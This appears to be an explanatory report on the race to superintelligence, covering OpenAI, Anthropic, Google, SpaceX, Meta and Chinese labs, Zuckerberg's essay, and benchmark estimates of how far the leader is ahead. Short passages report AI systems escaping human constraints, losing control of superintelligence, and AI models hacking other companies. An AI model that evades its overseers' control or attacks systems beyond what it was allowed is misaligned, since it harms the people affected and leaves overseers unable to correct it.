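# The race to superintelligence among American firms, Meta and Chinese developers, and whether the leader's lead would last

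## What is the race, and what would winning mean?

The race to superintelligence is a competition among a small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known American competitors are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook. Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. Governments also take part as customers, regulators and backers, and both Washington and Beijing treat AI as a source of national strength. Some people dispute the word "race", partly because it is used for three different contests with different prizes.

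### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. A chess program is not AGI, however strong, because it can only play chess. A single system that could prepare a company's accounts, diagnose a patient from test results and write a usable legal brief would come much closer. Definitions differ in how capable a system must be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the most competent humans as its standard and notes that a few people think AGI has already arrived.

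Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, including chip design and virology. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might stand as far above people as people stand above frogs or fieldmice. The word now has a second sense in official American usage. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on September 29, 2026 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so an official may now use the name for an ordinary chatbot.

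The frontier consists of the most capable models that exist at a given time, including unreleased ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, then among the best that anyone could buy. DeepSeek was still behind the frontier, because OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, the month before, though it didn't release it until April. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. With more compute, a developer can train larger models and run more experiments at once. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China.

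Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. Engineers at AI companies already hand much of their programming to AI agents, and Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably an early stage of recursive self-improvement. In the full version, a model designs, trains and tests its successor without any engineers, and the successor does the same job better. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to surpassing top human experts in every field. Some people expect takeoff to last much less than a year, while others expect it to be slow enough for societies to adapt.

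A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals if it chose to. A country would have one, for example, if its AI could locate every hostile missile submarine and mobile launcher and run a missile defence that let nothing through. Other countries' nuclear weapons would then no longer protect them, and the country with the advantage could dictate terms.

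### Three contests under one name

Companies compete for customers to gain revenue and, with it, the investment that pays for the next data centre. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that this market could tip towards a single winner.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that network effects, data and concentrated talent favour the firm that reaches advanced capabilities first, and that this firm may capture everything. A company that believes this will speed up whether or not its competitors do, because it can take the market if they hold back and will become obsolete if they press on without it. So far no firm has captured the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell rival models, and DeepSeek won users around the world with a model that only matched one OpenAI already had. Second place is plainly worth something, but it is less clear whether it earns enough to pay for the compute.

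States compete for power, which here means stronger armed forces, faster growth and influence over the technology that other countries build on. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* quotes one definition of victory, from David Sacks as the White House's AI adviser: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." The stack is the chips, cloud services and models. In *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes Chinese firms as competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, lists twelve things a country might lead in, from cyber defence to technical education, and points out that the same country need not lead in all of them.

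A state that comes second in a race can still gain a great deal. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The Soviet Union came second and still got what it most needed from the bomb, a way to deter the United States.

The remaining contest is to reach superintelligence first, which could give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief behind this contest, that beyond a certain point the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely or even increase it. If that is right, the runner-up gets only what the winner allows. The motive for racing can be defensive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) describe a view that a coalition of democracies should get there first to protect itself from authoritarian states armed with superintelligence,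 though they think such a race would defeat its own purpose.

First place could also turn out to be worthless, because the winner might lose control of what it had built. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) weighs this risk against the benefit of coming first. Its "winner's advantage", W, runs from 0, where coming first brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes all. C is the harm from a superintelligence that nobody controls, which the runner-up would suffer too. C may exceed 1, since human extinction would be a larger loss than any strategic gain. As a rough illustration that ignores what the rival does, if W is 1 and C is 3, a one-in-four chance of losing control cancels the whole expected gain, because 0.75 × 1 equals 0.25 × 3.

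Much of the disagreement over the word "race" arises because speakers mean different contests. Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* contrasts AI with the Space Race, which had an obvious finish line in landing people on the Moon. The writer Dan Wang, in a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute, sees no clear end point and no "shiny medal for first place", and says that his doubt is specifically about decisive strategic advantage. The competition for customers and national power has no finish line, since it continues after every new model. Only the contest for superintelligence might have one, and only if reaching it first would settle the competition permanently.

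### From Good to Trump

The idea that a single machine could be decisive is older than any of these companies. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also wrote that human survival depended on building it early.

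The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1990s. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humanity's position beside a superintelligence to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The book also extended Good's argument to competition between developers. It asked whether the leading project would gain an advantage over all the others, and introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage".

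The idea reached Washington within a decade. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how three beliefs spread in American policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got it first would gain lasting dominance. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, adopted a version of this view. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members approved, was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence priority rating so that suppliers would fill the project's orders first. Michael Kuiken, one of the twelve, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for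 the United States to be the first mover.

The commissioners' AGI would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what others call superintelligence. Their idea of winning also differs greatly from Sacks's, because the United States could supply 80 percent of the world's AI and still lose the commissioners' race to a Chinese laboratory with few customers.

Trump took up the language of winning soon after returning to office in 2025. The White House called its AI Action Plan of that year "Winning the Race", as Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They think the contest with China is neither a race nor worth running. Trump's best-known remark on winning came in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman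 had publicly agreed. A day later, at a golf tournament at his resort in Ireland, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next morning he wrote in a post that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (quoted in Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*), but he did not explain either time what winning AI would consist of.

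### Speed, care and whether a lead lasts

Amodei and Trump were arguing about how competition affects the speed of AI development and the care developers take. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats safety work as a tax on capability, because checks and staged releases reduce risk but slow a developer down. A developer that does this work may fall behind one that does not, and the fear of falling behind could push every developer to do less of it. Competition might also bring superintelligence sooner, which would leave less time for safety research.

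How long a lead would last affects what winning would mean. In the essay that Bauschard discusses, Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays made the case for an American sprint, likewise wanted a healthy lead partly so that the leader could "cash in" some of it to get safety right. On this reasoning, if rivals catch up quickly, the leader has little time for caution. If the first to reach superintelligence would stay ahead for ever, the leader has more time, but everyone behind has a strong reason to take risks now, while they can still catch up.

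### A lead in time and a lead in capability

All of this depends on what "lead" means, and people use the word in two ways. A lead in time is how long the follower will need to do what the leader can do today. A lead in capability is how much more the leader's systems can do than the follower's at the same moment. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, reported that experts put the American lead at a few months, which is a lead in time.

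The rate of progress connects the two. If the follower travels the same path as the leader, a fixed number of months behind, then

capability lead ≈ rate of progress × time lead.

The same lead in time means a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. If the leader improves by 12 points a year on some scale of ability and the follower is six months behind, the gap is 6 points. If AI then takes over much of the research and both improve four times as fast, a follower still six months behind trails by 24 points. The lead in capability can therefore hold steady or grow even as the lead in time shrinks. Asia Society reports that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models has narrowed from an estimated 12 to 14 months to roughly two or three. If progress had become five times as fast over the same period, the difference in what the models could do would hardly have changed.

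How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast one expects AI to improve. Aschenbrenner expected an intelligence explosion, and thought that a lead of months could then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he compared a lead of one to three years on superintelligence to the technological edge of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Someone who expects steady progress might think a few months' lead would produce only a slightly better product.

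A lead in capability, such as a higher test score, does not by itself give the leader power over others. As an example of such power, Bauschard describes a country whose AI can attack an opponent's weapons and infrastructure in ways the opponent can neither detect nor repair. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, picture AI development as a staircase of capability levels. They write that advocates of racing seem to imagine one step so high that whoever stands on it dominates everyone below, even those just one step down. If no single step is that high, the leader would have to be several steps ahead to dominate the others.

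## Who is racing, and for what?

Five American companies and about half a dozen Chinese ones train models at or near the frontier. Nearly all of them say they want AGI or superintelligence, so they differ more in how they fund the work than in their stated aims. A company that depends on investors has to keep showing progress, while one with a large advertising business can keep funding its work even if it gets there later than its rivals.

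### OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX

OpenAI, whose declared mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, has the most explicit timetable. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would be a large step towards recursive self-improvement. It is funding this work at a loss. 卜's *SemiAnalysis：Meta AI有望半年内超越谷歌，与OpenAI、Anthropic形成三足鼎立* reports estimates by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and data centres, that OpenAI drew more than 65 percent of its revenue in early 2026 from subscriptions and also served over 900 million free users at about $0.70 each a month. The free users therefore cost some $630 million a month, and the company's operating loss was about as large as its revenue.

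Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They say they compete because, if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. Anthropic sells its Claude models mainly to businesses, and 75 to 85 percent of its revenue comes from customers who pay according to how much they use. SemiAnalysis put its annualized revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and above $60 billion by July 2026, and expected an operating profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter.

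Google funds its laboratory, Google DeepMind, with revenue from search advertising and cloud computing, and it designs its own AI chips. DeepMind was pursuing AGI before Google bought it in 2014. Google has lately released its strongest models in stages. Gemini 4 Argon went first to selected users, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models.

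Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to "understand the true nature of the universe", and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought it in February 2026. SpaceX now competes through xAI's Grok models, but it also supplies its competitors. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) puts its sales of AI chips to Anthropic and Google at $26 billion a year. SpaceX therefore earns money when two of its rivals expand, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the first company to reach superintelligence takes everything.

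All four sell access to their best models but keep the weights private. OpenAI, Google and xAI have each published the weights of some smaller or older models, while Anthropic has published none.

### Meta's second attempt

Meta used to give its models away. Its Llama 3 models were the best open-weight models in the world when they came out in 2024. In July 2025, SemiAnalysis described the company's approach up to then as "AI Incrementalism", meaning that Meta used AI to improve its existing products, chiefly by recommending posts and targeting advertisements. Meta gave up little revenue by publishing the weights, because it wasn't trying to sell the models. Then Llama 4 disappointed almost everyone in April 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, rebuilt the whole AI organisation.

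The new division is called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) reported Zuckerberg's claim that Meta was "uniquely positioned to deliver superintelligence to the world" because it could build bigger data centres than the smaller laboratories. Meta put $14.3 billion into Scale AI, a supplier of training data, largely to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and his best staff. It spent more than $1 billion buying out the venture fund of two investors, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By the end of June 2025 it had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers from competitors, mostly from OpenAI, and some of its offers were worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A month later, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that the rest of the decade would probably decide whether superintelligence empowered individuals or replaced "large swaths of society".

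Hiring continued into 2026, as did work on training data. AI companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and is trained to favor the attempts that pass a check. Each task needs a realistic setting and a reliable way to mark the result, and good tasks are hard to write. Meta has assigned about 3,000 of its engineers to write them full-time. It also records employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements to base the tasks on real work. For comparison, Kan and colleagues note that experts working through Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of such tasks, logged hours equivalent to those of about 4,800 full-time workers in the second quarter of 2026.

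Spending on compute is even larger. Meta expects to spend up to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the previous year, according to eNCA's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). The company plans for 7 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and 14 in 2027, according to an internal memo that Reuters obtained. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Meta is building five campuses of a gigawatt or more each, in Ohio, Louisiana, Texas, Iowa and Indiana. Advertising pays for most of this. Meta's advertising revenue is $59.36 billion a quarter, according to PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers. At that rate, about seven months of advertising revenue would cover the year's spending if Meta had no other costs.

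Kan and colleagues projected that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026. They acknowledge that this overstates Meta's position in the race, because much of the compute will be used to choose posts and generate advertisements. They find Meta's training compute comparable to that of the other two companies when they count only the sites they assign to its superintelligence team. Some investors took press reports that Meta might rent out capacity as a sign of retreat. Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026) disagreed in *Meta Compute*, pointing out that Meta had contracted for more than 5 gigawatts from outside suppliers in six months.

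Meta's release policy changed along with its ambitions. Muse Spark, the new division's first model, came out in April 2026 and was the first Meta model without open weights (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark*, 2026). Meta has since resumed publishing some weights, but not those of its best models. It released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which runs on a personal computer, in August and those of Muse Spark Open in October. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open-weight model by some distance. Under its licence, businesses with more than $20 million in monthly revenue need a separate agreement to deploy it in a product. The stronger Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, released the same week as Muse Spark Open, are closed.

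### Zuckerberg's case for wide access

On August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg gave his reasons for Meta's effort in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks the main danger of superintelligence is that too few people will control it. People want incompatible things, he argues, so no single system could be benevolent to all of them, however carefully it is designed. He concludes that safety has to come from a balance of power, as it does in a democracy, and that the way to create that balance is to give everyone their own superintelligence.

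Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He thinks hacking works the same way: one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix weak points. This is fairly persuasive for software, which its owners can patch. It is much less persuasive for biology, because the victims of an engineered virus would have no chance to respond, unlike the parties in a court case, who have a judge and each get a turn. Zuckerberg admits that there are few precedents to go on. He would limit the physical production and distribution of dangerous materials, speed up cures, and "adjust our strategy" if harmful examples began to appear, but waiting for examples is a poor plan if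 the first one is a pandemic.

Zuckerberg wants to prevent "tyranny and surveillance" without leaving the state weak. Under his proposal, companies would give the government checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model partway through training, and lend it engineers to help repair critical systems. The public would then get the finished model without delay. Users would also have a private mode that even Meta couldn't see into. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) notes that Meta's policies currently let it train on nearly every interaction with its AI service, though it has added an incognito mode.

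In his argument about China, he writes that companies copy one another's innovations within months. But because people always want the best model, he considers even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", and he warns that a rule delaying American releases by a single month could put American leadership at risk. He allows that taking longer might be safer if American companies were more than a few months ahead. He wants the US to keep its export controls on chips and to build power plants and data centres faster, because China builds them more quickly. His claim that China adds a gigawatt or more of nuclear capacity every other week can't be right, because that would come to at least 26 gigawatts a year, and China's entire nuclear fleet was roughly 60 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

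Zuckerberg would not restrict Chinese open-weight models, and he defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". This suits Meta, which has spent most of the past two years behind companies whose models it could learn from. The principle would also protect DeepSeek, which Anthropic has accused of distilling its models. Zuckerberg is therefore asking Washington to keep chips from Chinese developers while leaving them free to learn from American models.

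The weakest part of the essay concerns recursive self-improvement. Zuckerberg writes that any company which doesn't give a substantial amount of compute to it "will inherently fall behind". He also warns that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. Suppose one company has a share *s* of the world's compute and makes it *m* times as productive, while nobody else improves. It then outweighs everyone else combined when

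*s* × *m* > 1 − *s*, which means *s* > 1 / (*m* + 1).

With *m* at 100, about 1 percent of the world's compute is enough. Zuckerberg proposes that Meta and others build enough compute to compete in self-improvement while leaving the "significant majority" of it for ordinary people's goals. But in this example, a majority of 98 percent would still lose. His proposal works only if several companies make the same discovery at about the same time, or if the improvement spreads quickly to the compute that serves the public. He mentions the first as a possibility but gives no reason to expect either.

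*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes two critics who raised other objections. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked how anyone at Meta could expect to control something far more capable. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open-source AI but thought that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's version of it. Lane has a point even where Meta publishes the weights. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, which would need 816 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. Hardly anybody has a home computer that could run it, so most people would have to rent access from a company that does.

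Zuckerberg offers to limit his own authority. Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This provides some check on him, but he controls a majority of the shareholder votes that elect the board.

### Has Meta passed Google?

On July 9, 2026, Kan and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, called it "very possible" that Meta would be better than Google within six months. They thought Google had faded badly and that Meta's rate of improvement mattered more than its position at the time. 卜 put the forecast more boldly and added that Google might drop out of the top tier for good if Zuckerberg kept spending.

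AI models are usually compared on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines a set of difficult tests into one score. The firm has replaced the tests more than once since the summer, and scores from different versions can't be compared. For example, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in September, but the firm's regularly updated page, *Muse Spark 1.3*, now lists its score as 37. Meta and Google can therefore be compared only on scores from about the same date.

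| 2026 | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | 62 (Muse Spark 1.3) | 59 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Mid-October | 56 (Muse Wonder Full) | 53 (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| November | 44 (Muse Wonder) | 61 (Gemini 4 Neon) |

Meta passed Google within eight weeks of the forecast. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) placed that model behind only two of Anthropic's. Google retook the lead over Meta with Argon on September 30, and Meta followed on October 12 with Muse Wonder Full, whose score is reported in Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). The margin was small enough that Lambert described Meta's new models as similar to Argon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Google took first place in the whole index on October 28 with a score of 59, by which time the order had changed three times in eight weeks.

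Google was still ahead of Meta in late November. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranks Neon third, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives Muse Wonder a score of 44, which understates Meta's position because Muse Wonder Full is the stronger version. Google and Meta are much closer on Arena, a site where people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them. On November 22, three Google models held the top places there, followed by Muse Wonder with 1,512 points to the leader's 1,528 (杨, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, 2026). Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the leading model to Muse Wonder about 52 times in 100.

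The forecast was right for parts of September and October but is wrong now, with about five weeks left. An ordinary customer might date the changes differently, since Argon and Carbon went only to selected users at launch and Neon was the first of the three to launch publicly. The bolder prediction, that Google might fall out of the top tier permanently, has held up badly, since Google led the index less than four months after the prediction appeared.

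### What the Chinese developers want

China's developers also range from start-ups to giants. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he also runs. Moonshot, a start-up backed partly by Alibaba, makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, grew out of Tsinghua University and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Alibaba funds its Qwen models with money from its online shopping and cloud computing businesses. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes most of its money from advertising, as Meta does. Huawei also trains models, but its larger role is making the AI chips that Chinese companies use when they can't get American ones.

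Most of these companies publish the weights of strong models and charge low prices, though ByteDance keeps its best models closed. eNCA credits the cheap models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot with pushing American companies to cut prices. Developers that publish weights still earn money by selling access to versions they host themselves, and Lambert notes that some now write licences to get a share of what other companies earn by hosting their models.

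Chinese developers are short of computing power. The United States has received 72 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers have shipped since 2022, and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Kan and colleagues wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". A week later Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranked it third in the world, at most three points behind the leader. American companies had stronger models in development, so Kan and colleagues may still have been right about the frontier, but they clearly overestimated how much the shortage was holding Chinese laboratories back.

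Whether China is trying to reach superintelligence is disputed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese government bid for AGI or superintelligence as a means of dominance. He thinks the story of such a race comes mostly from the United States and could become self-fulfilling if China responds to an American sprint with one of its own. Kyle Chan's account for Brookings of Chinese firms competing on efficiency and adoption is consistent with this view. Chan attributes their focus partly to the industry's constraints and partly to Beijing's priorities. Official policy supports the second explanation. The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 set adoption targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

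Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in interviews in 2023 and 2024 that the company's goal was AGI, and that the obstacle was the American ban on advanced chips rather than money. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was artificial superintelligence. Some of this is salesmanship, especially from Alibaba, which rents out data centres. But American executives have the same motive, so people who take Sam Altman at his word about superintelligence ought to have a reason for discounting Wu.

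The companies' behaviour doesn't settle the matter either, because the shortage of chips would produce much the same behaviour whatever they wanted. A developer with a tenth of the world's compute would work hard on efficiency and publish its weights to attract users and talent, whether it was seeking superintelligence or only wanted to sell cheap AI to factories. A better test would be what the companies did with plentiful chips. If they put most of the extra compute into training ever larger models and automating their own research, that would show the founders meant what they said.

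Beijing's statements are also ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators render as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The leadership may therefore have been thinking about AGI for years, or it may only have meant chatbots.

In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, said its language on existential risk was the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay counts against the idea that Chinese officials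 think of AI only as a tool for industry, but it does not show that they are racing for superintelligence. A government that believed the warning would have reason to hold back, and also to worry about what the Americans were building.

On this evidence, several Chinese founders probably want AGI or something beyond it, while the Chinese government mainly wants AI to be widely used and has not committed to a crash programme. This is quite different from the view in Washington that a rival government is racing to build superintelligence. It is only limited reassurance, because a Chinese company could get close to superintelligence without the government making it a national goal, just as American companies may.

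### What second place would cost

In the market for AI, Anthropic and OpenAI have the most to lose, because they have no older business to fall back on. Anthropic's customers pay by use and can leave quickly. In November, Gemini 4 Neon scored level with Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis's test of coding agents, and cost $6.86 a task compared with Claude's $15.47. OpenAI's subscribers may be more loyal, but OpenAI loses as much as it earns, so it needs new investment, and investors pay less for a company in second place.

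Google could lose some of the search business that funds the rest of the company if people took their questions to a rival's assistant, but it could still sell chips and cloud services to the winner. SpaceX already makes money from its rivals' growth. Meta's advertising doesn't depend on having the best model, but if another company's AI assistant became dominant, Meta could end up dependent on that company, as it already is on Apple. Zuckerberg has complained for years about Apple's control over what Meta can do on the iPhone.

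Moonshot and Zhipu already base their business on selling much cheaper models that are slightly behind the best. Huawei profits from Chinese demand for chips however Chinese models rank. The Chinese government wants AI in most devices by 2030, and it can reach that target with models that are a few months old.

Neither Meta's advertising revenue nor Moonshot's low prices would protect them if the first company to reach superintelligence gained a decisive strategic advantage. Zuckerberg's argument about self-improvement allows for that outcome, which helps explain why Meta is spending up to $145 billion in a year to avoid coming second, even though it could survive second place in the market.

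## How far ahead is the leader?

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly tied for the lead. The best Chinese models are probably four to nine months behind them. The range is wide partly because the models differ and partly because there are several ways to measure a gap.

### One scale for many tests

No single test can measure a lead for long. When a hard test is new, nearly every model scores close to zero, and before long the best models all score close to 100 percent. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) avoids this by combining dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one scale. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both.

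The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. As with degrees Celsius, the differences between scores are meaningful, but their ratios are not.

The scores are also estimates. In Epoch's September 2026 data, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores 157.3, with a 90 percent interval from 154.7 to 159.7. Epoch recalculates the whole scale as new results arrive, so a model's score can change after its release. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the model a score of 166, but by November Epoch's newsletter put it at 169.

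Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had improved by only 6 points a year.

### Turning points into months

One way to measure a gap in months is to count how long the follower takes to match the leader. For example, DeepSeek's R1 matched a result of OpenAI's o1-preview 4.3 months after that model's release. *How far behind are open models?* points out that it is unclear whether this was the gap in September 2024, when o1-preview came out, or in January 2025, when R1 did. Nobody can measure today's lead this way until a rival matches the leader's current models.

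The other way is to divide the gap in points by the frontier's usual rate of progress:

months ≈ 12 × (gap in points) / 14.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when Anthropic released it on November 9, 2026, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. By the formula, that is a lead of a little over four months. But eight days later, Hong (2026) reported for Epoch in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The formula gives the time the frontier usually takes to rise five points, not the date when a particular rival will release its next model, and OpenAI's was evidently almost ready.

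The length of the lead also depends on the assumed rate of progress. At six points a year, the same five points would equal ten months. The current rate may be above 14 points a year, since the frontier score in early November was higher than the roughly 168 projected from the trend Epoch fitted in September. If so, Anthropic's five-point lead was less than four months, although the recalculation of scores may explain some of the gap between the frontier and the trend.

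The two methods give quite different estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were behind by an average of eight points between January and May 2026. At 14 points a year, that is a lag of almost seven months, but Epoch put it at four months.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch's generous rule for a match. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of these trials, so an open model that is probably worse can still count as a match. Epoch notes that the lag would be six months if it required the open model to have the higher score.

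The remaining month probably arises because the frontier rises in steps. In Epoch's May data, Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind the best closed model when it came out on April 20. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points. When the gap is divided by the trend, that release adds more than a month to the lag. Matching adds only three days, because it measures the time since an earlier leader was last at Kimi's level, however far the newest one has jumped. As an estimate of how long it takes before anyone can download a model as good as what a company sells today, six or seven months is better than four.

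Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about seven points, so the gap had grown slightly.

### First place among the American companies

First place on the ECI changed hands nine times between March 2023 and June 2026, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held it for 16 days in the spring of 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro held it for 23 days that autumn. After June 2026, OpenAI took first place from Anthropic with GPT-6 Astra and then lost it to Fable 5.2, bringing the total to at least 11 changes in under four years.

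Some of these changes may be noise. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points in February 2024, far less than the uncertainty in either score. The count also makes the contest look more even than it was, because OpenAI kept regaining first place. It held the top score on about six of every seven days between March 2023 and June 2026. This is a real advantage, but OpenAI never pulled away, and its longest unbroken lead was its first, when GPT-4 stayed on top for almost a year.

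The table below shows each company's best score in Epoch's data of September 1, 2026. The trend column shows the company's gap to the leader divided by 14 points a year. The matching column shows the number of months since the world's best score was last at or below the company's.

| Company | Best model | ECI | Months behind, by trend | Months behind, by matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
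| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| SpaceX | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 155.2 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |

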